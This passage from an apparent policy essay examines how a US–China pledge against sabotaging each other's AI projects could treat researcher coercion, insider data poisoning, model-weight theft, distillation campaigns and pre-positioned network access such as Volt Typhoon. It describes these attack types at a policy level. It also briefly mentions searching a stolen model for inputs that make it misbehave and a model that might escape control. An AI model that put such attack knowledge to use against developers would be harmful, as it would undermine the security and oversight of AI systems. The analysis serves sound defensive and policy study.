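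In June 2025 Israel openly killed Iranian nuclear scientists, some of them at home, as part of its air campaign. One was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bombing in 2010. Israel's ambassador to France told the Associated Press that at least 14 scientists had died and that losing them all had set the programme back by years. David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, replied in effect that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades.

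Both could be right, since Iran might keep the knowledge and still need years to train replacements. AI researchers publish much of their work and move between companies, so their knowledge is probably spread more widely. But few people have run the largest training projects, and a developer that lost several of them at once could be in serious difficulty.

### A person is not a facility

Suppose five engineers know how to keep a training run stable, and losing them would delay the developer by 39 days. A rival government could cause that delay by having them killed or by paying for them to have better jobs elsewhere. Both would affect the project equally, as with the missing chips, but only the killing would be a crime against the engineers.

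A destruction-only pledge protects "facilities, equipment, models or data". It would forbid bombing an empty laboratory but not shooting its researchers on their way home. The British and American sabotage laws discussed earlier, which protect property, have a similar gap. Legislators could leave people out because murder and kidnapping were already crimes.

A defender of the narrow text could make the same argument about states. In peacetime, an agent who kills a scientist in another country already violates that country's sovereignty and the victim's right to life, so the pledge doesn't need to repeat the prohibition. This is reasonable, but the law is less settled in wartime, when governments disagree about whether a civilian scientist working on weapons can be a lawful target. If the pledge listed buildings but not the people in them, a frightened government might also conclude that the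 other side cared less about the people.

A lawyer could try to stretch the interference definition to cover people, arguing that killing an engineer who keeps a cluster running impairs a working system. This reading would protect the cluster's technicians but not the chief scientist planning next year's model. It might also make recruitment count as interference, because a developer rarely consents when someone hires its technician away. The pledge would do better to mention people explicitly than to rely on the interference definition.

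The hindrance definition is too broad. It would cover the killings, but also refusing a doctoral student a visa, imposing an exit ban or running a generous recruitment scheme, whenever the government meant to slow its rival. Few governments would let a rival question their motives for each immigration decision. China's new regulation also provides for refusing entry to foreigners on its sanctions lists, so Beijing would have to give up some of its own powers.

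### Forbidding coercion but not border controls

A middle position would forbid coercing people who work on the rival's AI project, while leaving each state free to control its own borders. Killing or detaining these people or threatening their relatives would break the pledge, but refusing them visas or offering them jobs would not. Drafters could borrow from the UK's National Security Act, which defines coercion for the separate offence of foreign interference. The Act's examples of coercion include violence, damage to property or reputation, financial loss, and threats of any of these.

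Exit bans are hard to classify because they are both a form of border control and a way of coercing individuals. Limiting the pledge's clause on researchers to people who already work on a rival's project would help. The clause would then not cover a Chinese exit ban on DeepSeek's staff, but it would arguably cover China's ban on the Manus founders from the time Meta bought the company.

Washington's U.S. persons rule also uses the threat of punishment to take people away from Chinese employers, so if the pledge covered chipmakers as well as AI developers, Beijing could call that rule coercion too. The U.S. rule does leave people more choice, since an American engineer can keep a Chinese job by giving up citizenship, though that is a serious sacrifice. Gerald Yin, founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, has renounced U.S. citizenship and restored Chinese nationality, according to Caixin's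 *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026), though he may have had other reasons. The Manus founders had no comparable option. A clause could therefore forbid physically holding a person to keep them from the rival's project and still let each state set conditions on its nationals' employment. Beijing would probably give up more under that wording and might want something in return.

Governments would also disagree about which legal grounds were pretexts. Chinese officials questioned the Manus founders about investment rules, and the American case against Meng concerned bank fraud. A pledge could not forbid legitimate arrests, and each government would call its own arrests legitimate. But a detention involves a named person and a date, so the other government can ask for the evidence. That is easier than proving why officials refused thousands of visas.

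The middle position does not work by itself against a recruited insider. Suppose a rival's agents pay an engineer to corrupt a developer's training data. The engineer agrees without coercion, and the payment looks much like recruitment, but the damage makes this sabotage. The interference definition covers it because the developer gave the engineer access to the data but did not consent to its corruption. The pledge would also need to forbid acting through others, as the agreement between India and Pakistan does.

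Changing what the agents do to the engineer, and what they want in return, shows which provision applies:

| | To corrupt the training run | To resign |
|---|---|---|
| Agents threaten the engineer | Interference definition and coercion clause | Coercion clause only |
| Agents pay the engineer | Interference definition only | Neither |

The coercion clause has to accompany the interference definition, because if drafters added it to a pledge that covers only destruction, a government could pay an engineer to slow a training run for a month without breaking either provision. An insider who only copies the model weights raises a separate question, because copying does not impair the model.

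A pledge that covers only acts that impair a system would also miss an engineer who has taken money to sabotage one but has not yet acted. The pledge could forbid recruiting anyone for sabotage, much as British law punishes preparation, but the other side would struggle to detect a breach. Hendrycks and colleagues list insider threats among the problems that technical fixes alone cannot solve. American laboratories would therefore keep vetting their staff, and the US government would keep vetting visa applicants, whatever the Chinese government had promised.

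A promise not to threaten employees' relatives would be somewhat easier to check than a promise not to offer bribes. An employee who receives a threat may report it if the employer and the police can be trusted to help, but one who has taken a bribe has good reason to keep quiet.

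## Espionage and the theft of model weights

A bribed engineer might copy a developer's model weights instead of corrupting its training data. The developer would still have a working model, but its rival would have the same one. This is espionage, in which a state secretly obtains information that someone else is trying to keep from it. Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint would let espionage continue, and a non-sabotage pledge could do the same. Model weights are the hardest case for that approach, because producing them is the purpose of the developer's project.

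### A crime at home and a habit abroad

Almost every country punishes foreign spies, and most also spy on other countries. The UK's National Security Act has separate offences for obtaining protected information, obtaining trade secrets and committing sabotage, so a British prosecutor can charge someone with stealing a file without arguing that copying damaged it. American law defines economic espionage as stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

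The law between states is more permissive. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow an army at war to gather information about its enemy, and allow the enemy to punish a captured spy after a trial. No treaty generally prohibits espionage in peacetime. A government that uncovers a spy ring usually prosecutes the agents, expels diplomats or imposes sanctions, and can do so without showing that the other state broke international law.

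The Tallinn Manual takes a similar approach to computers. Under rule 32 of the 2017 edition, cyber espionage in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, but the method used may. For example, hackers who disable a system while copying from it may violate sovereignty. Most of the manual's experts also thought that an agent who enters a country and copies files there violates its sovereignty, even if copying the same files from abroad would not.

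Most of them held that severity alone makes no difference, even for very serious thefts. A few thought that some losses, such as that of nuclear launch codes, are so grave that copying violates sovereignty. A lawyer who wanted to protect model weights could start from this minority view. The comparison is imperfect because launch codes might help an enemy interfere with the weapons, whereas a copy of a model gives no control over the original.

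Some governments and scholars reject the majority's starting point. Brazil, whose president the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly spied on, stated in 2021 that intercepting telecommunications violates state sovereignty. The legal scholar Russell Buchan argues that cyber espionage also violates it. France's view that any unauthorised penetration of its systems is a breach seems to lead to the same result, though governments continue to spy despite these objections.

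Two governments could exempt espionage from a pledge without settling the legal question, but they would have to define the term. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, counts cyberattacks by spy organisations on critical information infrastructure as espionage. Its list of such acts includes *pohuai*, or sabotage. If the pledge exempted "espionage" without defining it, a Chinese lawyer could argue that the exemption covered disruption as well. Exempting "copying or observing information" would be safer.

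### What the owner keeps

Security engineers distinguish three properties of a computer system that an attacker can breach: confidentiality (nobody else can read the data), integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability (it is there when the owner needs it). Copying weights breaches only confidentiality, so the developer can go on running the model, selling it and training its successor.

Copying therefore falls outside the destruction-only and interference definitions, unless the intruders also slow or break something. It usually falls outside the hindrance definition too, because a thief normally wants to speed up its own work, not slow the victim's. The hindrance definition would, however, cover a government that stole a model and published the weights to ruin the developer's business.

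One argument for treating theft as seriously as sabotage is that it can also cause the owner a large loss. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security experts, weights represent billions of dollars in research and development. They lose much of their value to the owner if a rival obtains them.

Suppose that an American developer is 180 days ahead of a Chinese one. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, described a gap of about this size in 2025. Interrupting the American training run, as in the earlier invented example, would delay it by 39 days and leave a lead of 141. Stealing the finished weights would not delay the American developer at all, but it would immediately wipe out the lead in that model. The theft is therefore much worse than the interruption if harm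 is measured by the lead, but it does no harm if the test is whether the project still works.

The theft would not make the two sides equal for long, because the thief would still need enough chips to run the model for many users, and the weights would not reveal everything about how to train the next model. But the owner could never make the weights secret again, whereas a stalled cluster can recover fully. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online for anyone to download.

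A stolen copy can also help a later attacker. Its holder can search indefinitely for inputs that make the model misbehave, without the developer seeing the tests. If the American armed forces or an electricity company used the same model, any weaknesses found would be very useful to an attacker. But the harm would come from exploiting them, and a pledge could forbid that without forbidding the copying.

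### Messages, designs and the Ding case

Spies can learn about a rival's AI by reading its staff's messages, stealing its algorithms and designs, copying its weights or distilling its models. Reading messages is closest to traditional espionage. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal messaging system at OpenAI and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, as the *New York Times* reported the following year. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Such messages can show a foreign government how far a project has got, though they may also contain technical secrets.

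A stolen algorithm can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it to train many models. It is also harder to guard, because an important improvement may fit on a few pages, or an engineer may remember it and take it to a new employer.

The best-documented recent theft from an AI developer involved hardware and software designs. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was discussing a senior post at one Chinese technology company and founding another. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

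In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August, ruling that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains that economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, while theft of trade secrets does not.

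Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai and plans to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. Judge Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

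The State Department responded separately in October by sanctioning Ding's company and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

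The sanctions show that the US government can punish a theft without calling it sabotage. The trial suggests that a pledge against theft would be hard to enforce. Prosecutors had the suspect and the stolen files, but after an 11-day trial they still could not satisfy a judge that Ding meant to help the Chinese state. A government that suspected a breach of a pledge would not need proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it would often have much less evidence.

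### How well developers protect weights

No publicly known case appears to involve a state copying the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might not notice the theft or might not disclose it.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which described 38 kinds of attack and set out five security levels. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers that a developer could expect to stop:

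| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A government that feared an American monopoly on superintelligence would presumably make stealing the weights a top priority, so only SL5 security would be enough to stop it. Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could yet reach that level, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

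Developers have improved their defences since then. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced stronger protection for weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Such limits work because weight files are large. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. At 10 megabits a second, copying it would take about 18 days, which gives the developer time to notice the theft. Anthropic did not claim this protection would stop a state-sponsored programme aimed specifically at the company, so the protection falls below SL4.

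Outside assessments are more pessimistic. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. In spring 2026, experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues still listed a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights among the most important things for the field to develop. Some of the agenda's lead contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI developers and could profit from this advice. No leading developer appears to have claimed to meet SL5 since.

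The United States would gain a good deal from a promise not to steal model weights, because its own are vulnerable to theft. China would gain less, because many of its leading developers publish their weights, so there is nothing to steal. China might therefore treat such a promise as a concession to the United States.

### Distillation

A company can distil a stronger model without breaking into the developer's private systems, by asking the model a very large number of questions and using the answers for training. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to competitors distilling a developer's models without permission.

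In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google complained of similar attacks, and Google described one involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to the national security site Lawfare.

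The US government soon took up the complaint. In an April memo to federal agencies, Kratsios accused actors based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

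China rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance", as quoted in Chan's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

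The ministry is right that the technique is neutral, but this does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. The American figures measure the volume of the Chinese companies' queries, which is a poor guide to how much their models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter because it supports export controls. It argues that Chinese progress owes a lot to distillation, which would mean that the controls work better than they seem to.

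Even if every allegation is true, distillation is a poor fit for a non-sabotage pledge. The American model keeps working, and the Chinese companies want to catch up, not slow anyone down. They are also companies, not governments. The advisory describes the campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government that knows about a company's conduct has not necessarily ordered or supported it. Developers and governments can deal with distillation through contracts, account checks and trade measures.

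Defences against distillation may be harder to classify. Anthropic is working on safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training a competitor's model. Making answers less useful is a refusal to supply. It would be much closer to supply-chain tampering if an American agency had a developer put hidden faults in its answers so that a Chinese model trained on them would later fail.

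### Stolen weights on the MAIM ladder

In their diagram of an escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues put "model weights stolen" on the covert-sabotage rung, next to degrading training runs and making chips fail more often. They put spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings on the rung below. But their written examples of covert sabotage include tampering with weights and not stealing them.

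One possible justification is that theft narrows the gap in capabilities between the two countries. A reader who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay in defence of MAIM calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" for this reason. Wildeford and Delaney themselves treat theft as a reason why one country might never become dominant.

This justification covers too much, because hiring the rival's researchers, distilling its models, or working faster would also narrow the gap. Under MAIM, states sabotage a project because it might give a rival dominance or because the rival might lose control of it, and the justification fits only the first reason. Stealing the weights may reduce the danger of dominance, but it worsens the danger of losing control, because two governments would then have a model that might escape.

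The ladder could also be ranking acts by how much they alarm the victim, but that would not make theft a kind of sabotage, since different kinds of act can be equally alarming. Theft's placement would make sense in such a ranking, because a government would probably react more strongly to losing its best model than to learning that someone had read an engineer's messages. Gekker and colleagues also discuss theft and sabotage together, and want the United States to decide in advance how it would respond to each, possibly with sanctions.

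A third justification for treating copying as sabotage is that an intruder who can copy the weights has reached the most closely guarded part of the project and might be able to change them. But permission to read a file is often separate from permission to alter it, and a pledge can forbid the alteration itself. Whether the pledge should also forbid keeping access for later disruption is a separate question.

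The diagram is therefore a useful guide to escalation but not a definition of sabotage. A pledge based on its rungs would treat stealing model weights as seriously as ruining a training run, even though the theft leaves every machine running.

### Spying as reassurance

The practical argument for leaving espionage out of the pledge is that neither government would stop spying. A promise that both sides expected to break would also weaken the rest of the pledge, since every spy one side caught would be evidence of the other's bad faith.

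A more positive argument is that a government that can see what its rival is doing has less reason to assume the worst. Hendrycks and colleagues list espionage and verification among the things that could make MAIM more stable. The superpowers accepted similar reasoning in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences. Those limits depended on spying, so each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly its spy satellites.

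Satellites can count missile launchers, but they reveal much less about AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on MAIM, points out that a country might stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and alarm a rival that could see only the chips. New algorithms may matter as much as hardware, and satellites can't see them, which is why the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A government may need sources inside a project to judge it properly.

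Whether those sources would prevent an attack depends partly on how worried the government already is. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's new data centre is part of a bid for dominance. Its spies would raise the alarm in 90% of real bids, but also in 20% of harmless cases, so they would raise it 27% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2). After an alarm, the chance of a real bid would be 0.09 / 0.27, or one in three. Without an alarm, it would be 0.01 / 0.73, or about 1.4%.

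A very frightened government that would attack at any risk above 5% would attack if it had no spies, but hold back 73% of the time if it had them. A calmer government that would attack only at a risk above 30% would hold back without spies. With them, it would attack 27% of the time, and two-thirds of those attacks would hit harmless projects. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how spying calms some governments and provokes others. More accurate spying would reduce mistaken attacks by both governments.

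The main counter-argument is that a government can use the same information both to reassure itself and to choose targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues say espionage comes first because a state has to know what to target before it can sabotage anything. A map of a developer's network shows how advanced the project is and which systems it depends on. If the developer finds an intruder, it cannot easily tell which of the two the intruder wanted to learn.

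AI Frontiers adds that there is no sharp line between watching a rival and stealing its secrets, and that spying can cause a crisis. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the dispute wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later. If an American company found Chinese hackers in the systems storing its model weights during the last weeks of an AI race, the company and its government might expect the worst.

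These are better reasons for each side to spy carefully, and perhaps to offer inspections that would make some spying unnecessary, than for the pledge to ban espionage. A ban would probably not reduce the number of spies by much, and the remaining spies would collect the same targeting information. A separate promise about theft for commercial gain is more realistic, and the United States and China made one in 2015.

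### Forbidding alteration and leaving copying aside

In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment proposed a rule that distinguishes copying financial data from altering it. G20 states would promise not to manipulate the integrity of financial institutions' data and algorithms, not to knowingly support anyone who did, and to help each other stop such attacks. The rule did not cover spying, so an intelligence service could still read a bank's records to trace a terrorist group's money.

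The scholars thought that governments might accept this because nearly all of them depend on a financial system that people trust. A bank in Shanghai, for example, may suffer if records in New York become unreliable. There was already some evidence of restraint. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly considered a cyberattack on Saddam Hussein's bank accounts and dropped the idea for fear of wider financial damage. Rival AI developers have much less of a common interest, and a Chinese developer may benefit when an American model fails. Their common interest would have to come from fear of retaliation, or of a sabotaged model that behaves dangerously.

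The rule still offers useful wording, because it would make an intruder liable for changing data even before the change did any harm. That would cover the dormant fault, which the interference definition handles badly. But the Carnegie wording deals with integrity, and an attack that merely stopped a machine might fall outside it:

| Act | What it breaches | Carnegie wording, applied to AI | Interference definition |
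|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights | Confidentiality | Allowed | Allowed |
| Planting a dormant fault in weights | Integrity | Forbidden | Unclear until triggered |
| Stalling a training cluster without altering data | Availability | Probably allowed | Forbidden |

A pledge that forbade altering a rival's models or data and impairing its systems would not cover copying those models or data.

A ban on alteration is also somewhat easier to check than a ban on copying. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of a saved model, store it safely and compute it again later. If anyone has changed even one number in the weights, the two fingerprints will almost certainly differ, whereas copying the weights leaves the fingerprint unchanged. The method does not work on a model during training, because its weights keep changing, but it does work on versions saved along the way. A mismatch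 cannot identify the intruder, but it would give a government definite evidence of a change to raise through the new incident channel.

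## Hidden access installed in advance

Altering a saved model changes its digital fingerprint, while an intruder who only stays hidden in the network leaves the fingerprint unchanged. This pre-positioned access does no damage while it is unused, so the destruction-only and interference definitions do not cover it. But if the state later decides to disrupt the rival's project, it will already have done much of the work.

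### One foothold, two uses

A hacker who wants to read a developer's files has to prepare in much the same way as one who wants to shut down a training cluster. Both have to enter the network, obtain an account with enough permissions, learn which machines do what, and keep a way back in. Their actions differ at the end, when the spy copies files and the saboteur deletes them or stops the machines. Intruders usually go after administrators' accounts, which often allow both.

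Espionage can therefore turn into an attack without a second break-in. A government might send hackers into a rival's cluster in March to find out how a training run was going, become alarmed by what they reported, and order them in June to sabotage the run.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan argues that hacking worsens the security dilemma, an old idea from international relations in which one state's efforts to protect itself frighten other states, which respond in ways that frighten the first. Hacking makes this worse because serious, targeted damage takes long preparation. A state can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but to damage a particular computer system, it usually has to get inside beforehand, study the system and perhaps test its code on a replica. The resulting attack is hard to use against anything else. A government that wants to be able to disrupt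 a rival next year may therefore have to break in this year, even if it wants the option only as a deterrent.

Governments also break into networks to defend their own. Buchanan describes a case from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, in which NSA hackers traced a Chinese hacking group to five of the computers it worked from. They found the group's new tools and a list of future targets, which helped American defenders block its attacks.

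The victim of such an intrusion cannot easily tell whether it is defensive or preparation for an attack. Its leaders have to judge by how far they trust the other government and how important the network is, and they may fear the worst. Even a correct judgement may later become wrong, because the intruder's intentions "can change overnight", according to a Modern War Institute review of the book. Buchanan says the hackers who wiped computers at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intruder has. A Lawfare review describes the result as a cycle in which states enter foreign networks whenever they can and treat intrusions into their own as threats.

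However, defenders can sometimes learn something about an intruder's purpose from where it goes and what it takes. American agencies relied on such evidence in the best-known case of pre-positioned access.

### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US government says works for the Chinese state. In May 2023, Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a crisis (Bamber and Shelley 2026, *Major Cyber Incident*).

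American agencies went further in a joint advisory with four allied countries on 7 February 2024, reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The agencies had found the group mainly in communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large American military bases. It had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies said with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical equipment, and feared that they would do so in a crisis or a war. A US government press release from the same day, carried by the TSA (2024), described the attacks that China seemed to be preparing as "destructive".

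The agencies inferred this purpose from the group's behaviour, which they called "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little except look around and renew their stolen passwords, sometimes returning to the same organisation for years. In one case they reached a control system and could have reached another. The agencies warned that such access could let the hackers tamper with server room cooling or disrupt energy and water controls.

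This is the victim's assessment, and the agencies did not report that the group had disrupted anything. But the assessment is persuasive, because a water company has few secrets that would justify five years of spying. The case is still hard to classify, and Bamber and Shelley describe it as both a long-running espionage campaign and preparation for disruption in a conflict over Taiwan.

Beijing has denied responsibility. Its officials used to blame a criminal group or make counter-accusations, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. At a private meeting with American officials in Geneva in December 2024, however, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to the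 *Journal* passage quoted by Paganini (2025) in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. The *Journal* called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission (Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). The account comes from unnamed people and reflects how the American delegation understood the Chinese one. If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing was also using the access as a warning, which it could do only because Washington had found it.

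Exposure has not stopped the group. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted a network of hijacked devices the hackers used to hide their traffic. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the hackers came to rely on a replacement that had been in use since late 2023. Researchers at the American company Lumen found that the hackers could assemble a new chain of hijacked devices in less than two minutes. The researchers have notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms, energy and water organisations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who say Energy Department facilities have also been affected. The chains are not the footholds, but they conceal where the hackers are coming from. If China promised to withdraw from American networks,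 Washington would therefore find it very hard to check whether the hackers had left or returned.

### China's accusations against the United States

In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized three internet domains that it linked to another Chinese group, QTFY. The group's hacking platforms had been used against NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate, among others, according to Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign*. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the American statement lacked evidence and accused Washington of the same conduct. He said the NSA had been "pre-positioning capability to disrupt China's National Time Service Center", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026*.

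The centre, in Xi'an, generates and maintains China's standard time. China's Ministry of State Security made the accusation public in October 2025. It said that the NSA had exploited flaws in employees' mobile phones to steal information from March 2022, and had used stolen login details to enter the centre's computers from April 2023 (Bloomberg Law, *China Says It Found Evidence of US Cyber Attack on State Agency*, 2025). The ministry also counted 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" (Fortune, 2025). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily listed possible consequences ranging from power cuts to failed space launches (Cui, *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, 2025).

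The ministry called its evidence irrefutable, but an ordinary spy would also steal phone data and log in with stolen passwords. The claim about disruption rests largely on how much harm an attack on the centre could cause. It is still plausible. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning, though President Trump denied the report.

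Washington and Beijing therefore condemn much the same conduct in each other, and neither openly admits to it. This gives someone drafting the pledge some shared language, but it does not mean either government would stop.

### Whether any case involves AI

No public case appears to involve a state keeping access to an AI developer or data centre in order to disrupt it. The nearest cases look like espionage. In July 2025 the Chinese security company QiAnXin described a group, NightEagle, that it believed operated from North America (Cimpanu (2025), in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*). An unnamed expert later told Global Times that the group's targets included Chinese companies working on AI and large language models, and that its main aim was to steal information (Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*). The expert said the group stole emails from one unnamed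 victim for nearly a year.

The American security company CrowdStrike similarly said in June 2026 that China-linked hackers wanted American AI technology and had "maintained persistent access" to North American technology organisations, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hackers who keep access for months could also use it for sabotage, but neither company's findings, as reported, show that anyone intended to.

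The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred, as it is for stolen weights. Volt Typhoon has already entered the kinds of power and water companies that data centres depend on. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the top priority in AI security.

The theory of MAIM gives states a reason to seek this kind of access. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Prepare cyberattacks for AI datacenters" among the technical tasks of deterrence, but their escalation ladder does not include such preparation. A government that followed the theory would probably need hidden access to its rival's projects and could describe that access as espionage.

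### Four places to draw the line

A pledge could forbid entering the rival's systems without permission, entering certain parts of them, leaving a disruptive tool there, or actually causing disruption.

A ban on entry would be the simplest to apply. If investigators found a Chinese intelligence officer's hackers in an American developer's network, that alone would break the pledge, and nobody would have to prove what the hackers intended. The ban would cover every foothold in the network, including one that only let the hackers read messages. It would not cover an employee who already had permission to be in the network, or a foothold at the developer's power company unless the pledge also protected suppliers. Neither government is likely to accept such a ban, because it would have to stop hacking the other's AI projects for information, even for defence or to check that the other was not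 making a bid for dominance.

A ban based on location would still allow most of that spying. It would put off limits some systems that offer a spy little to learn, such as those that control a data centre's power, cooling and fire protection. Hackers in a server room's cooling controls would break the pledge even if they had changed nothing. They would have no good excuse for being there, which reduces the uncertainty central to Buchanan's dilemma.

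A government would still have some reason to spy in these places, because a data centre's electricity use gives a rough idea of how hard its chips are working, which could help show whether a big training run has begun. The two governments could remove that excuse by exchanging figures on electricity use. A more serious weakness is that the ban would not cover hidden access to the training cluster, which both spies and saboteurs want.

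The farther a location ban extends from the data centre, the more each state gives up. If it covers only equipment on the site, each state loses one way of stopping the other's AI. If it also covers the public grid, each loses access that its armed forces may want to use in a war over Taiwan, and China would have to withdraw from many of the places where American agencies say they have found Volt Typhoon.

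A ban on disruptive tools would apply to programs that delete or corrupt data or disable systems, wherever an intruder left them. A spy has no need for a program that erases disks, so finding one would be strong evidence of a plan to do harm. But the ban would not cover most of what Volt Typhoon did. Once inside a network, its hackers rarely used malicious software. They used stolen accounts and the network's own administrative tools instead, and anyone using an administrator's account can delete a model with ordinary commands.

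A government could also keep the tool at home and send it shortly before the attack. It would therefore give up little by accepting the ban, and the other side would gain little reassurance, except where the target was cut off from the internet and the tool had to be in place beforehand.

A ban on activation forbids only the disruption itself, as does the interference definition used alone. Both governments could sign without closing any footholds. The advantage is that finding an intruder would not prove that the promise had been broken, so the government that found one could raise the matter through the new incident channel without having to decide whether the whole pledge had collapsed. But it would have no assurance that the intruder was not waiting for an order.

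The following invented cases show how the bans differ when each stands alone, with the location ban limited to power, cooling and fire systems:

| What the intruder does | Entry ban | Location ban | Tool ban | Activation ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads engineers' messages | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Waits in the cooling controls with a stolen account | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
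| Leaves an unused deletion program in the training cluster | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Runs the deletion program | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The location and tool bans make sense only as additions to a ban on disruption, since a pledge that protected the cooling controls but let someone erase the model would be absurd. A pledge with all three bans would still let a hacker with a stolen administrator's account wait inside the training cluster. Only the entry ban covers that case, and governments are least likely to accept that ban.

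A ban on altering data, like the one the Carnegie scholars proposed for banks, could accidentally become a ban on entry. Volt Typhoon's hackers selectively deleted computer logs to hide what they had done. If logs count as data, any spy who does the same breaks the pledge. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify that the ban covers only models, training data and the software that runs the models.

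Any ban on access would also have to deal with existing footholds. Suppose the two governments sign in 2027 and, a year later, an American company finds Chinese hackers in a system they entered in 2024. Beijing might have kept the foothold deliberately, or a hacking team might have failed to clear it out. A withdrawal period would help, as would an understanding that each side would report what it found before accusing the other of a breach.

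### Whether a dormant implant breaks international law

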